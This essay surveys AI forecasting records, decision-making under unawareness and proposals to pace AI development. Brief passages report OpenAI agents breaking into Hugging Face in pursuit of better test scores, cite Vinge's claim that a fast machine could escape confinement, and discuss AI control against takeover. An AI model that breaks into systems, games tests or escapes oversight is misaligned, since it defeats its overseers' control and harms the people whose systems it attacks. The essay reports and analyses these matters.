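On Metaculus (2021), a public forecasting site, the median forecast in October 2025 for when the Navier–Stokes conjecture would be proved false was 2081. OpenAI later announced such a proof. Only 12 people had answered, and some of them presumably thought the conjecture was true, so the date reflects doubts about the conjecture being false as well as doubts about AI. Sixty-one people had forecast when anyone would solve the next Millennium problem, and their median was July 2030. Users also did better on a question posed by isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* By November 2025, 230 forecasters together gave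 this a 38% chance.

Forecasts missed by more on the Riemann Hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026. thezvi notes that Metaculus forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July. They had moved the date up to 2035 just before the proof appeared, but were still nine years off. Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window.

Understanding AI reports that the institute's superforecasters gave a 10% probability to any additional Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026. If "additional" meant after Navier–Stokes, they had just seen one solved and still thought another unlikely. If "solved" meant recognised by Clay, as in LEAP's question, no proof produced in 2026 could have counted in time, and 10% was too high. Taken at face value, the forecast was poor but not absurd, since events given a 10% probability should happen one time in ten.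 Anyone who said 50% gave the event five times the probability, and so deserves more trust next time.

The best-known mistaken forecast is from Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, but reports differ on what he predicted. According to thezvi, Tao said 35 days before the proof that the problem needed "something beyond current AI" and suggested "maybe 2050". Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports him saying that people and AI might manage it by 2050. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that he thought it could not be expected before 2050. A proof in 2026 refutes the last version but is consistent with "by 2050". Either way, it seems to count against his view that a new kind of AI would have to come first.

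With thousands of people making predictions, a few will always be right, and some did foresee a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Matt Schwartz won $200 on a bet he made in December 2024 that someone would prove it by the end of 2026. In July 2026 a writer known as Myk named 21 November, the day the Lean community endorsed the proof. But Myk also predicted in the same piece that the halting problem would dissolve the following February, which suggests that the date was luck.

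### Dates that came too soon

Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. In 1965 Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was off by at least four decades.

Vinge was more careful. In 1993 he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, but because enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, he also gave dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The essay in Telling the Future uses the thirty-year forecast and counts the deadline as a few years past. By the dates Vinge gave, the deadline is the end of 2030.

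It may be hard to say whether Vinge was right. The event hasn't happened by Bostrom's definition, because no system greatly outperforms people in virtually all domains. But Vinge also counted people closely linked to computers, and in 1993 he thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. Someone who wanted to call his prediction correct could already find a reason to, which makes it less impressive than its dates suggest.

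*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is easier to grade because it describes events almost month by month. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027. In early 2026, the project graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed, while most of the descriptive predictions were on track. If that pace continued, events the scenario sets at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029.

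METR's later findings at Anthropic suggest that the pace may have changed. Two of the scenario's writers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their own dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Because of this reversal, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) examined whether other experts had done the same.

Executives have also predicted progress too early. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Two months later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. In May 2026, eight months after the six-month deadline, AI was writing just over 80% of the code at Anthropic itself, where adoption was presumably as fast as anywhere. Amodei was right about the direction and wrong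 by perhaps a year. That error is modest compared with Simon's, but it would matter to an employer who had stopped hiring programmers because of the forecast.

AI Digest's readers, who follow AI closely, overestimated how soon the public would worry about technology but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and only about 0.6% did. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, but it grew closer to fivefold. These results only partly fit the view that people underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how soon it will matter, which is roughly what Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel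 as saying.

### Abilities in the wrong order

In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt joked about a person who thinks that AI will prove the Riemann Hypothesis in 2026 but that Apple won't deliver a version of Siri based on a language model until 2027. The joke worked because that order of events seemed ridiculous. AI did help to prove the hypothesis in 2026, and thezvi judged that the new Siri, which runs on Google's model, exists but isn't good.

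Before he made his forecast, Mayland had warned himself about Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, are often easy for computers, while things people do without thinking, such as picking up objects, are often hard for them. He worried that he would rate the Millennium problems as very difficult for AI only because they are very difficult for him.

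Vinge also got the order of developments wrong. In 1993 he thought it very likely that people would reach superhuman ability more easily by linking themselves to computers than by building AI from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems when it produced the human brain. Since then, electrodes in the brain have helped some paralysed patients communicate, but AI built from scratch has advanced much further.

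AI matched the best human forecasters sooner than some experts expected. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. Cowen was right. By July 2026 AI systems had matched superforecasters on the institute's own test, and on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a professional forecaster says he had doubted this a year earlier because he assumed that forecasting relies on a feel for how things usually go, which comes from life experience. He now thinks that people often use judgement because they lack time for analysis, and an AI system can do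 in half an hour research that would take him a week.

Mistakes about the order in which AI abilities will arrive matter because people treat one ability as a warning of another. Yudkowsky says people had named a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. That works only if a machine that can prove it can also do dangerous things, or soon will. Understanding AI raises the possibility that such skill doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code, so a machine could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky replies, in effect, that skill at code is enough for AI to become dangerous, because machines can also test improvements to AI. His warning therefore depends more on the growth models than on the proof.

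### The forecasts now standing

Forecasters disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive, in large part because they are forecasting different things. The Metaculus figure below comes from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog (2026). Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts in late 2023 and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

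| Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial system beats professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
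| Metaculus users, September 2026 | One system passes a long, hostile Turing test, assembles a model car, and does well on exams in many subjects and on programming problems | 2033 |
| AI Digest readers, around the start of 2025 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2030 |
| Researchers, for AI Impacts, late 2023 | The same wording as AI Digest's, if science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
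| The same researchers | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |

In their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead forecast a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder. It exists once the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 they said their dates had become slightly earlier. A company could have an Automated Coder years before any of the events in the table, or only months before if they are right about feedback.

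The median expert in LEAP gives an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. Someone who held both views would give a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of agreement by 2050. Because the experts' upper quartile is 2065, this person would not reach an even chance until the late 2050s. The date also refers to the panel's agreement that AGI exists, which might come some time after AGI does. In 2025 readers criticised the Forecasting Research Institute for how it had presented answers to an earlier question of this type, and the institute revised its report (see the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*).

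The AI Impacts survey shows how much a question's wording can affect forecasts. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Yet the same researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years later than every task. They can't all have had a considered reason for this gap. More likely, the word "occupation" made them think of particular jobs, such as nursing and plumbing, that "task" didn't bring to mind.

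But differences in wording can't explain all of the spread. AI Digest's readers and AI Impacts' researchers used the same definition, and their answers still differed by 17 years. The readers answered more than a year later, after a good deal of progress, and people who choose to fill in a survey about rapid AI progress are likely to expect it. Within LEAP, where everybody has the same definitions, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A clear definition would therefore reduce the spread in the table, but much of it would remain.

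### The questions nobody wrote

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Arthur C. Clarke distinguished two ways forecasters go wrong. In a failure of nerve, they have all the facts they need but refuse to accept what follows. The astronomer Simon Newcomb, for instance, argued that flying machines were impractical shortly before the Wright brothers flew. In a failure of imagination, the decisive facts are still undiscovered, and forecasters leave no room for them. The philosopher Auguste Comte declared in 1835 that nobody would ever know what the stars are made of, but within a few decades astronomers could work it out from their light.

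Most of the underestimates above look like failures of nerve. The panellists who predicted 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro could see how fast scores on similar tests had been rising, and those who underestimated progress in cybersecurity could also see a trend. Tao's mistake was almost the opposite of Comte's. He allowed for undiscovered ideas, and apparently expected the proof to need more of them than it did.

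Comte at least knew what he was ruling out, whereas nobody in 1890 would have thought to predict X-rays or rule them out. Clarke put X-rays on a list of discoveries that had surprised everyone. He also listed inventions that people had anticipated for centuries, such as flying machines.

The record of AI forecasts has the same gap. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026) asks for questions with an objective answer that will be known by the end of the year and a source that settles it. These rules are sensible, but they mean that every question concerns something its writer has already imagined. We could grade a million such forecasts and never find an error of kind. At most, we might notice that a question no longer makes sense. For example, AI Digest asked readers to predict whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but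 OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so the question had no answer.

We can also look for errors of kind by taking surprising events and checking whether anyone had described them beforehand. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face surprised OpenAI, but Vinge had argued in 1993 that confining a fast-thinking machine was impractical because it would work out how to escape. He did not foresee that the agents would be after better test scores. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, may be a better candidate for an error of kind. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. Even so, researchers had already wanted machines that learn from a few examples, though hardly anybody expected to get one by training a program to predict the next word.

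This evidence suggests that errors of kind have been rare in AI so far, but it is weak, because old predictions are often vague enough to fit almost anything and we are bad at noticing abilities we have no name for. A fairer test would be to collect all the questions that forecasters have written by 1 January, wait a year, have a separate group list the most important developments in AI, and count how many of them none of the questions covered. This would soon take little human effort, since AI forecasters can write their own questions, as Toby Shevlane of the forecasting company Mantic says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. We don't know whether they would think of things that people don't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* warns that they have been shown to work well only on traditional questions, and that a year or so ago they did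 significantly worse on questions that began with "if".

### What the record justifies

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) points out that a perfect forecasting score means nothing if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise, so we can only compare forecasters with one another. But people have clearly been able to foresee some AI progress. A few hundred newsletter readers predicted the FrontierMath result to within a point a year ahead, and Cowen and Hassabis were right about much larger changes.

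For abilities that a computer can test, such as mathematics and programming, the record supports earlier dates than most experts have given. But wrong forecasts on different benchmarks aren't separate pieces of evidence, because one unexpectedly good model can prove a dozen of them wrong at once. Forecasters can also overcorrect. In the week after the Riemann proof, a betting market's probability that someone will settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. thezvi, who had thought 5% too low, called that an overreaction.

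Until somebody builds a superintelligence, the only predictions of its arrival that can have failed are those that were too early. This is why the older record seems to support later dates. A prediction of 2100 may be just as wrong as Good's, but we can't know that yet. The failures of Good and Simon are therefore a reason to distrust confident dates, but hardly a reason to move our own dates back.

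We also can't simply apply the correction from benchmarks to other forecasts. A panellist who expected AI to solve programming problems five years later than it did may be underestimating its progress everywhere, or may be right that law, management and nursing will take much longer. In any case, the experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose by only 0.2 on a ten-point scale between summer 2025 and spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

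The record justifies wider distributions. Metaculus users gave only a 25% chance that anybody would solve the next Millennium problem before March 2028, and OpenAI announced its solution eighteen months before that date. Simon's prediction, by contrast, was decades too early. A forecaster who predicts superintelligence in 2045, give or take five years, is claiming more precision than anyone has shown over so long a period. They could reasonably keep 2045 as the middle of the range while taking both 2030 and 2080 seriously.

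## How to choose when some outcomes cannot be listed

Someone who widens a forecast to cover 2030 to 2080 still has to list what might happen in those years, and the standard way to make decisions also requires a list of possible outcomes. For each option, you list the outcomes, give each one a probability and a value, multiply the two, and add up the results. The total is the option's expected value, and you choose the option with the highest.

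This works well for a lottery, because the organisers publish the prizes and the odds, but less well for superintelligence, which may do something nobody had thought to forecast. An outcome missing from the list adds nothing to the total, however good or bad it would be.

### How unawareness differs from low probability

Economists and computer scientists have long been interested in unawareness, but philosophers took it up only recently, as Steele and Stefánsson note in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021). In one of their examples, a conservationist in Australia wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or go on paying people to dig it up. She thinks there is a 90% chance the moth will eat the cactus and a 10% chance it won't. It has not occurred to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself.

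Leaving that outcome off her list is different from giving it a low probability. If she had put it at one in a thousand, she could have multiplied that by the damage, looked for evidence and perhaps changed her mind. Without it, her probabilities still add up to 1 and her arithmetic is correct. Being less confident wouldn't help her either. If she lowered her 90% to 60%, the other 30% would go to the possibility that the moth ignores the cactus, the only other outcome on her list.

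Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in her decision without more evidence or reflection. So a person can be unaware of a risk because she has forgotten it or because she lacks the concepts to describe it. The people who built Iceland's first hydroelectric plant in 1904, when imported coal was an alternative, did not consider climate change. They arguably made the right choice while unaware of one of the best reasons for it.

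People can become more aware in two ways. Suppose a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat has considered only whether her landlord will raise the rent. If she realises that he might sell the property, she adds a possibility to her list, which Steele and Stefánsson call expansion. If she realises that interest rates might rise, she splits each possibility on the list in two, which they call refinement.

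### Slow, fast and unlisted futures

Suppose a health ministry is planning a twenty-year programme to train radiologists, whose work AI may take over. Its forecasters expect AI to improve slowly. The ministry can commit to the whole programme, keep its options open by training people in short stages, or stop. The table gives invented payoffs, with the probability of each future in brackets.

| | Slow progress (0.80) | Fast progress (0.15) | Unlisted future (0.05) | Expected value | Largest regret |
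|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the forecast | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8.3 | 5 |
| Keep options open | 7 | 6 | 4 | 6.7 | 3 |
| Stop | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3.4 | 7 |

Commitment has the highest expected value, at (0.80 × 10) + (0.15 × 2) + (0.05 × 0) = 8.3.

Another rule, minimax regret, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given future is the gap between what it yields and the most that any option would yield there. Commitment yields 2 in the fast future, where the best option yields 6, so its regret is 4. In the unlisted future its regret is 5. By this rule, the ministry should keep its options open.

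If commitment has a payoff of −40 in the unlisted future instead of 0, its expected value falls to 6.3, and keeping options open is the better choice under both rules. The two options have equal expected value when that payoff is −32. The probability matters just as much. If the payoff is −40 and the other two futures keep their relative probabilities, commitment has the higher expected value when the unlisted future has a 4% chance, but not when it has a 5% chance. Nobody can justify −40 over −20, or 5% over 4%, because nobody knows what the unlisted future contains.

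The regret rule uses no probabilities, but it still requires the payoffs. If short training stages had a payoff of −1 in the unlisted future, their largest regret would be 6, and the rule would favour commitment in the original table.

The rule also depends on which options people have thought of. If the original table had a fourth option that yielded 12 in the unlisted future and 0 in the others, the largest regret from keeping options open would rise to 8, while the largest regret from stopping would stay at 7. Under the rule, the ministry would then choose to stop. There may be an option like this that nobody has thought of.

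### The catch-all outcome

The table's unlisted column is a catch-all outcome meaning "none of the above". Including it lets the probabilities cover every possibility. When people discover a new possibility, they only have to split the catch-all into the part they can now describe and the rest.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all for "every other way the world might be" works as a general account of unawareness. To understand it, you would need some idea of the whole set of possibilities, so that you could subtract the ones you know, and it is hard to see how anyone could have that idea. A catch-all would also misdescribe the thinking of people who don't realise they might be missing something. Steele and Stefánsson do accept a subjective catch-all, which stands only for whatever a person suspects she has left out, and the ministry's third column is best read as one of these.

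The ministry might be able to estimate the column's probability by looking at old plans and counting how often something important happened that none of them mentioned. The payoff is much harder to estimate, since the column might contain a cure for most cancers or a collapse of the hospital system. An average of past surprises would help only if future ones resembled them, and a superintelligence may be a reason to think they won't.

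The economist G. L. S. Shackle thought we couldn't work out even the probability. He suggested asking instead how surprised we would be by each outcome. Degrees of surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total, so someone who discovers a new possibility need not take probability away from the old ones. But the ministry couldn't multiply them by payoffs in the usual way, so it would need a different rule for choosing.

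### Revising beliefs after a discovery

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, called reverse Bayesianism, for revising probabilities when a new possibility turns up. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, people who rule out a possibility share its probability among the others in proportion to how likely each was. Under reverse Bayesianism, they take probability from the old possibilities in the same proportion and give it to the new one.

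Suppose the ministry first considered only slow and fast progress, with probabilities of about 0.84 and 0.16, a ratio of 16 to 3. It then thinks of a third future and gives it 0.05. Under the rule, the first two probabilities fall to 0.80 and 0.15, which keeps their ratio at 16 to 3. But the rule provides no basis for giving the third future 0.05.

The rule can also go wrong when a discovery changes what the existing evidence means. Suppose the ministry took fast progress seriously because AI systems had suddenly improved a lot on a test of reading scans. A colleague then points out that the test images might have been in the systems' training data, which nobody there had considered. The improvement is now weaker evidence of fast progress, so the ratio should shift towards slow progress. Steele and Stefánsson also argue that the rule has counterexamples, and they discuss a restricted version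 of it. A defender could reply that the ministry has also learned something about its evidence, and that ordinary updating explains the shift. That seems fair, but the rule then covers only discoveries that have no bearing on the evidence, and few important discoveries are like that.

A bigger limitation is that the rule applies only after the discovery, by which time the ministry may have spent the money. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people can often predict that they will become aware of something new, but not what it will be. They mention solar radiation management, a way of cooling the planet. Even its supporters admit that nobody can yet predict its worldwide effects. Steele and Stefánsson think a rational person can allow for such discoveries without departing far from the standard theory. In a later paper, Karni and Vierø modelled people who expect to meet something they can't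 describe. We can use their model to infer from a person's choices how she feels about that prospect, but not to work out how she ought to feel.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, took a more practical approach called robust decision making. They start with a plan and look for the conditions in which it would fail, whereas analysts usually agree on a forecast first and then look for the best plan. Lempert's team runs a computer model thousands of times with different assumptions, identifies what the failures have in common, changes the plan to deal with them and tests it again. The team then shows decision-makers what the extra protection would cost.

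The researchers used this method with a water agency in southern California. The agency's plan did badly mainly in futures that combined a drier climate, less rain soaking into the ground, and larger cuts in imported water than expected. The agency could watch for these conditions without first agreeing on how likely they were.

The health ministry could do something similar. If we leave out the unlisted future, commitment has a higher expected value than keeping options open when the chance of fast progress is below 3/7, or about 43%. An official who puts the chance at 15% and a colleague who puts it at 35% can therefore agree on what to do without settling their disagreement.

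This helps when people disagree about probabilities, but it helps less with unawareness, because the computer can vary only what somebody has put in the model. A plan that survives ten thousand simulated droughts may still fail if a new industry moves in and doubles the demand for water. It might survive if it includes spare capacity, which is useful in many kinds of shortage. So a plan that is robust to many listed futures may also do well in some unlisted ones, though we can't tell from the simulations which ones.

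### DiGiovanni's argument

All these methods assume that a rough judgement about the unlisted future is better than none. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni disputes this for impartial altruists, people who want to do whatever is best for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, gives an argument with three premises:

1. An impartial altruist who prefers one act to another needs a reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, who could weigh up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
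2. If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no reason to expect the idealised version to rank the act higher, lower or equal.
3. Her understanding is that coarse, partly because she is unaware of so many consequences.

He concludes that she has no impartial grounds for preferring any act to any other. This differs from a tie, because even the smallest extra benefit to one act would break a tie but might not decide the choice here.

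*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) makes this precise by replacing each expected value with a set of them, one for every reasonable way of filling in the details. One act is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every one of these ways. In the ministry's table, suppose that any payoff from −40 to 0 is reasonable for commitment in the unlisted future. The expected value of commitment then ranges from 6.3 to 8.3. Keeping options open has an expected value of 6.7, which falls within that range, so neither option is better than the other.

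His main example is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing damage even if they have the wrong goals. He estimates that someone's work on it might lower the chance of a permanent takeover by such systems by two percentage points, or raise it by one, for instance if AI companies become complacent. He says he made these figures up, and argues that nobody has grounds for narrower ones. The ideas that occur to us are also a biased sample, because we tend to think of those that interest us or favour what we already want to do.

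DiGiovanni doesn't extend this to everyday decisions, where people understand how things work and have a long record of success. In his view, people would also still have reasons to be honest and compassionate, but those reasons would not come from calculating total consequences.

### The replies

The most natural reply is that the unknown effects cancel out. The philosopher William MacAskill has said that an act's unforeseen harms are balanced by the chance that it does more good than expected, so we can decide using the effects we can estimate. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall is no reason to think they balance exactly. Discovering a new consideration should also change what we expect of those still undiscovered, which would upset the balance. A reader, Robi Rahman, replied that we would then have information about our bias and should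 correct for it. DiGiovanni said that this information suggests corrections in several directions, and that we can't tell from it what the overall correction should be.

Some critics argue that our guesses about which acts do the most good should be somewhat better than chance, because forecasters do better than chance on hard political questions by using precise numbers that they can't fully justify. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has direct evidence of success at predicting an act's total consequences. He seems right that a good record on elections is only weak evidence about a civilisation run by superintelligences. He accepts that it is still some evidence, but says that we can't tell how to weigh it against our biases.

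It is also unclear how coarse our understanding has to be before we should stop trusting our best guess, as Jim Buhler argues in *The Train to Arbitraryland*. DiGiovanni puts the threshold where the answer starts to depend on arbitrary choices about the details. By that test, we should also stop trusting our best guess in some local decisions about superintelligence. The health ministry, for example, cares only about its own patients over twenty years, yet its choice depends on whether somebody writes 0 or −40.

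Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, shows that a clueless person can sometimes rule out an act. In an example like his, you have no idea how likely some claim is. Option A pays 100 if the claim is true, option B pays 100 if it is false, and option C pays 40 either way. Neither A nor B beats C at every probability, so by DiGiovanni's rule neither is better than C. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 50 whatever the probability is, which is always higher than C's 40, so you can rule out C.

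This seems to refute, at least in principle, the claim that no act is ever better than another, but it is harder to apply to real decisions. Thornley suggested that we could rule out donating $5.00 if no amount of reflection would show it to be better than donating $4.99 and better than donating $5.01. A reader pointed out that the three might tie, and Thornley accepted that his test doesn't work. He still thinks we can ask whether reflection could ever show an act to be at least as good as every alternative, but says this is much harder to answer.

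Thornley's essay won a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good. The competition attracted 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). In an entry that shared second place, Magnus Vinding objected that a single extreme estimate can stop one act from counting as better than another. He proposed degrees of preference, and one of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the ministry, this gives (7.3 − 6.7)/1 = 0.6, which favours commitment. But if the worst reasonable payoff is −80 instead of −40, the result is −0.2, which favours keeping options open. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, likewise worried that the ends of such ranges are too vague for the formula to be reliable.

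Other replies change the question an altruist should try to answer. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* recommends starting with the reasons for and against particular acts. Another approach, called bracketing, is to set aside the consequences we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. The entry that shared second place with Vinding's applies bracketing person by person, so that one act is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. DiGiovanni liked its method but expects it to give little guidance, since almost anything we do is good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

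The judges did not award the competition's largest prize, worth up to $50,000, because no entry had significantly changed their minds. Their decision isn't strong evidence for the argument, since DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and Clifton had supplied some of the argument's key points.

### What flexibility costs

Even someone who accepts most of DiGiovanni's argument might think it safe to learn more and keep options open. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* notes that learning and building up resources are supposed to help with almost any goal, and calls it hard to believe that even these can't be justified. DiGiovanni doubts that leaving decisions to a better-informed future avoids the problem, because our preparations could backfire too.

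An ordinary organisation can set that doubt aside, but it still gives something up by staying flexible. In the original table, keeping options open scores 3 points less than commitment in the slow future, which is the most likely one. On average, the ministry loses 1.6 points by keeping options open. A government that made ten such decisions this way would give up 16 points, perhaps without an unlisted future ever occurring. Even if commitment scores −40 in an unlisted future, flexibility leads by only 0.4 points, and that lead would disappear if short training stages scored 6.4 instead of 7 in the slow future.

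The table also leaves out some drawbacks. Some plans work only if other people believe the planner will stick to them. Few students will start long training for a job the ministry may soon abolish, and hospitals may put off buying scanners if they don't know who will use them.

Keeping options open is worthwhile only if the ministry will learn something useful while it can still act on it. Radiologists take years to train, so a ministry that waits to see what AI can do before training more may in effect be choosing to stop training them. If AI improved as quickly as in the fastest models of self-improvement, five-yearly reviews would come much too late.

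### Can precaution justify anything?

If an unlisted disaster can overturn a decision, people can cite one against any plan they dislike. An opponent of the training programme can write −40 in its unlisted column, or −400 if −40 doesn't change the decision. A supporter can do the same to the option of stopping it, perhaps because an unknown disease might appear that only human radiologists could diagnose. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. Acting and not acting both carry risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids both.

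The objection works against anyone who relies only on the fact that something terrible might happen. It is weaker against someone who can point to a known feature of one option that would make surprises worse or harder to undo, and who has checked the alternatives for the same feature. The conservationist knows that the moth breeds and that she can't call it back, even if she doesn't know what else it might do. If she pays people to dig up cacti and something goes wrong, she can send them home the same day. This is a reason to put a lower number in the moth's unlisted column, but it doesn't settle whether that number should be −4 or −40. The cactus also keeps spreading while she waits, and that may be hard to reverse too.

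The Australians did release the moth in the 1920s, and it destroyed the prickly pear without becoming a pest there. In 1957 people took the same species to the Caribbean for the same purpose. By 1989 it had reached Florida, where it attacks native cacti.

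## What governments, companies and individuals are advised to do

Advice about superintelligence depends a good deal on how much each adviser assumes we can foresee, because advisers have no comparable case to look at. The people who took the moth to the Caribbean had at least seen what it did in Australia.

People who want governments to prepare assume we can predict many of the problems and roughly when each will arise. Those who want to slow AI down assume less about the problems, but they need a way to measure progress to know when to do so. Supporters of a ban think we know enough about superintelligence to say that nobody should build it yet. Advocates of resilience need to foresee the least, because they recommend measures that would help in many different futures.

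### Problems that can wait and problems that can't

Some people who expect superintelligence think that only one problem needs work now, which is alignment, or making sure that an AI system has the goals its makers intended. If alignment fails, the system takes over and no other preparation matters. If it succeeds, we can ask the system to solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept that some problems can wait for such help, but argue that many can't. Their test comes down to three questions:

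1. Will the problem arise before AI can help us solve it?
2. Will the best chance to deal with it pass before then?
3. Could work done now change when the help arrives, who can use it or what kind of advice it gives?

If all three answers are no, the problem can wait.

One of their examples of work that can mostly wait is searching for new drugs by hand. Suppose that in five years AI will be far better at this than people. A drug found next year would help patients in the meantime, but after five years AI would soon surpass whatever the early searchers achieved. The drug could also still be found later, because the molecules will still be there. Only the third question gives a reason to act now, since collecting good data could bring the better AI forward. A charity that accepted the forecast might therefore spend less on searching and more on data.

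The United States and China need to agree to share the benefits of superintelligence now, while neither knows which of them will reach it first. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. If the value of a share grows with its square root, for instance, and having everything is worth 1, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 and the gamble only 0.2. Once one country has won, it has everything and no reason to sign a deal, although a superintelligence might then be able to draft a much better one.

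The best argument for preparing is that delays in human institutions are much easier to foresee than technology. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians serve for years at a time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted almost 60 years. We can therefore foresee that rules from 2027 might still apply when a superintelligence arrives, even if we don't know what it would do in space.

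But we can apply the test only to problems that somebody has listed. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their list is incomplete, and that technologies nobody has imagined might make up most of what is coming. The test also depends on the order in which abilities arrive, which forecasters have often got wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend some measures that would help with almost any problem, such as letting civil servants in sensitive jobs use the best AI models and training them to do so before the need arises. These measures seem sensible. Long-lasting rules are riskier, because a 60-year treaty stays in force even if its drafters misunderstood the problem.

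### Watching and pacing

Chan and colleagues advise governments to design measures in advance and activate them when the evidence warrants it, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking.

Chan and colleagues would require AI companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI systems influence high-stakes research decisions. Auditors could work inside the companies, much as the American nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants. If progress became too fast, a government could limit how fast capabilities grow or shut down particular experiments. They also want emergency plans for major cyberattacks, biological threats, large job losses, international instability and loss of control over AI. They warn that a government could abuse badly designed powers,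 for instance by slowing every company except one it favoured.

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They were asking for the ability to slow down, which someone could support without thinking it should be used yet.

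Dario Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

- each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee;
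- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn a lot about alignment from existing models.

One advantage of pacing is that it doesn't require knowing when superintelligence will arrive. A speed limit applies mainly when progress is fast, which is when it is most useful, and it does little harm when progress is slow because it rarely applies. A company can also end a delay whenever it likes.

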